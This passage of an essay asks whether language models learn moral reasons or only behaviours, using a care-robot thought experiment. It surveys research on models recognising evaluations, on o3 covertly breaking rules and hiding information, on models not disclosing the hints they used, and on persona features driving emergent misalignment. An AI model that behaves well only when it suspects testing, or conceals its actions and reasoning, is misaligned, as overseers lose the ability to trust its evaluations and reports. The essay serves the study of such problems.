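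An experiment could test how much further than this a model goes. Engineers might train several copies on the same thousand decisions to leave tablets alone, each with a different explanation. One copy would learn that patients need the tablets, another that tablets are expensive, and a third would get explanations shuffled at random. If the explanations affect what the copies learn, the first should leave a cheap hearing aid that the patient needs, while the second might take it. Both would be following their explanations, so this result wouldn't show whether a model can tell that the first explanation justifies leaving the tablets and the second hardly does. To test that, the engineers would have to give a model both explanations and see which it accepted, in cases where its training text hadn't already provided the answer.

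In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that it generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose, partly because narrow rules may generalise badly. If a model learned always to recommend professional help when people discussed their feelings, even when this did them no good, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Betley and colleagues' experiment raises the same worry, which Anthropic's example extends to behaviour that looks harmless.

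A company that trains a model on reasons also decides which reasons count. *Governing AI through character* describes "moral compression", in which diverse moral languages and disagreements are reduced to a portable principle, label or ranking that engineers can train on. Anthropic's choice of principles, prompts and thresholds then builds its own judgements into the model before the model is given any case to assess. A robot trained on well-explained principles could still learn explanations that the patients would reject.

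### Recognising a test

All of this evidence is weaker if models behave differently when they realise they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Moral dilemmas with two neatly balanced options must be among the easiest tests to recognise.

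Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models written principles against deceiving the people they work for. In simulated tasks, the share of runs in which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert acts rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect they are being tested.

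A model's written reasoning helps researchers spot such suspicions but is an incomplete record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time.

Researchers can intervene on a model's internal activity to check whether it behaves better because it recognises a test, which its written answers alone cannot show. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, so part of the model's good conduct had depended on recognising them.

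*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains some of the results about insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in models trained on bad examples and that also responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary model made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in a corrupted one made the answers better. Many different kinds of conduct therefore share a cause that researchers can find and adjust. This counts against the idea that such models work like a table of answers, in which someone could change one row without affecting the others.

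The shared cause here seems to be something like the type of character the model is playing, and a model could play a decent character without representing why a particular act is wrong. To learn whether a robot left the tablets because the patient needed them, researchers would have to find what in the model represents her need and alter only that. If the robot then took both the tablets and the hearing aid but still waited its turn at the lift, that would be good evidence that it had originally left the tablets because she needed them.
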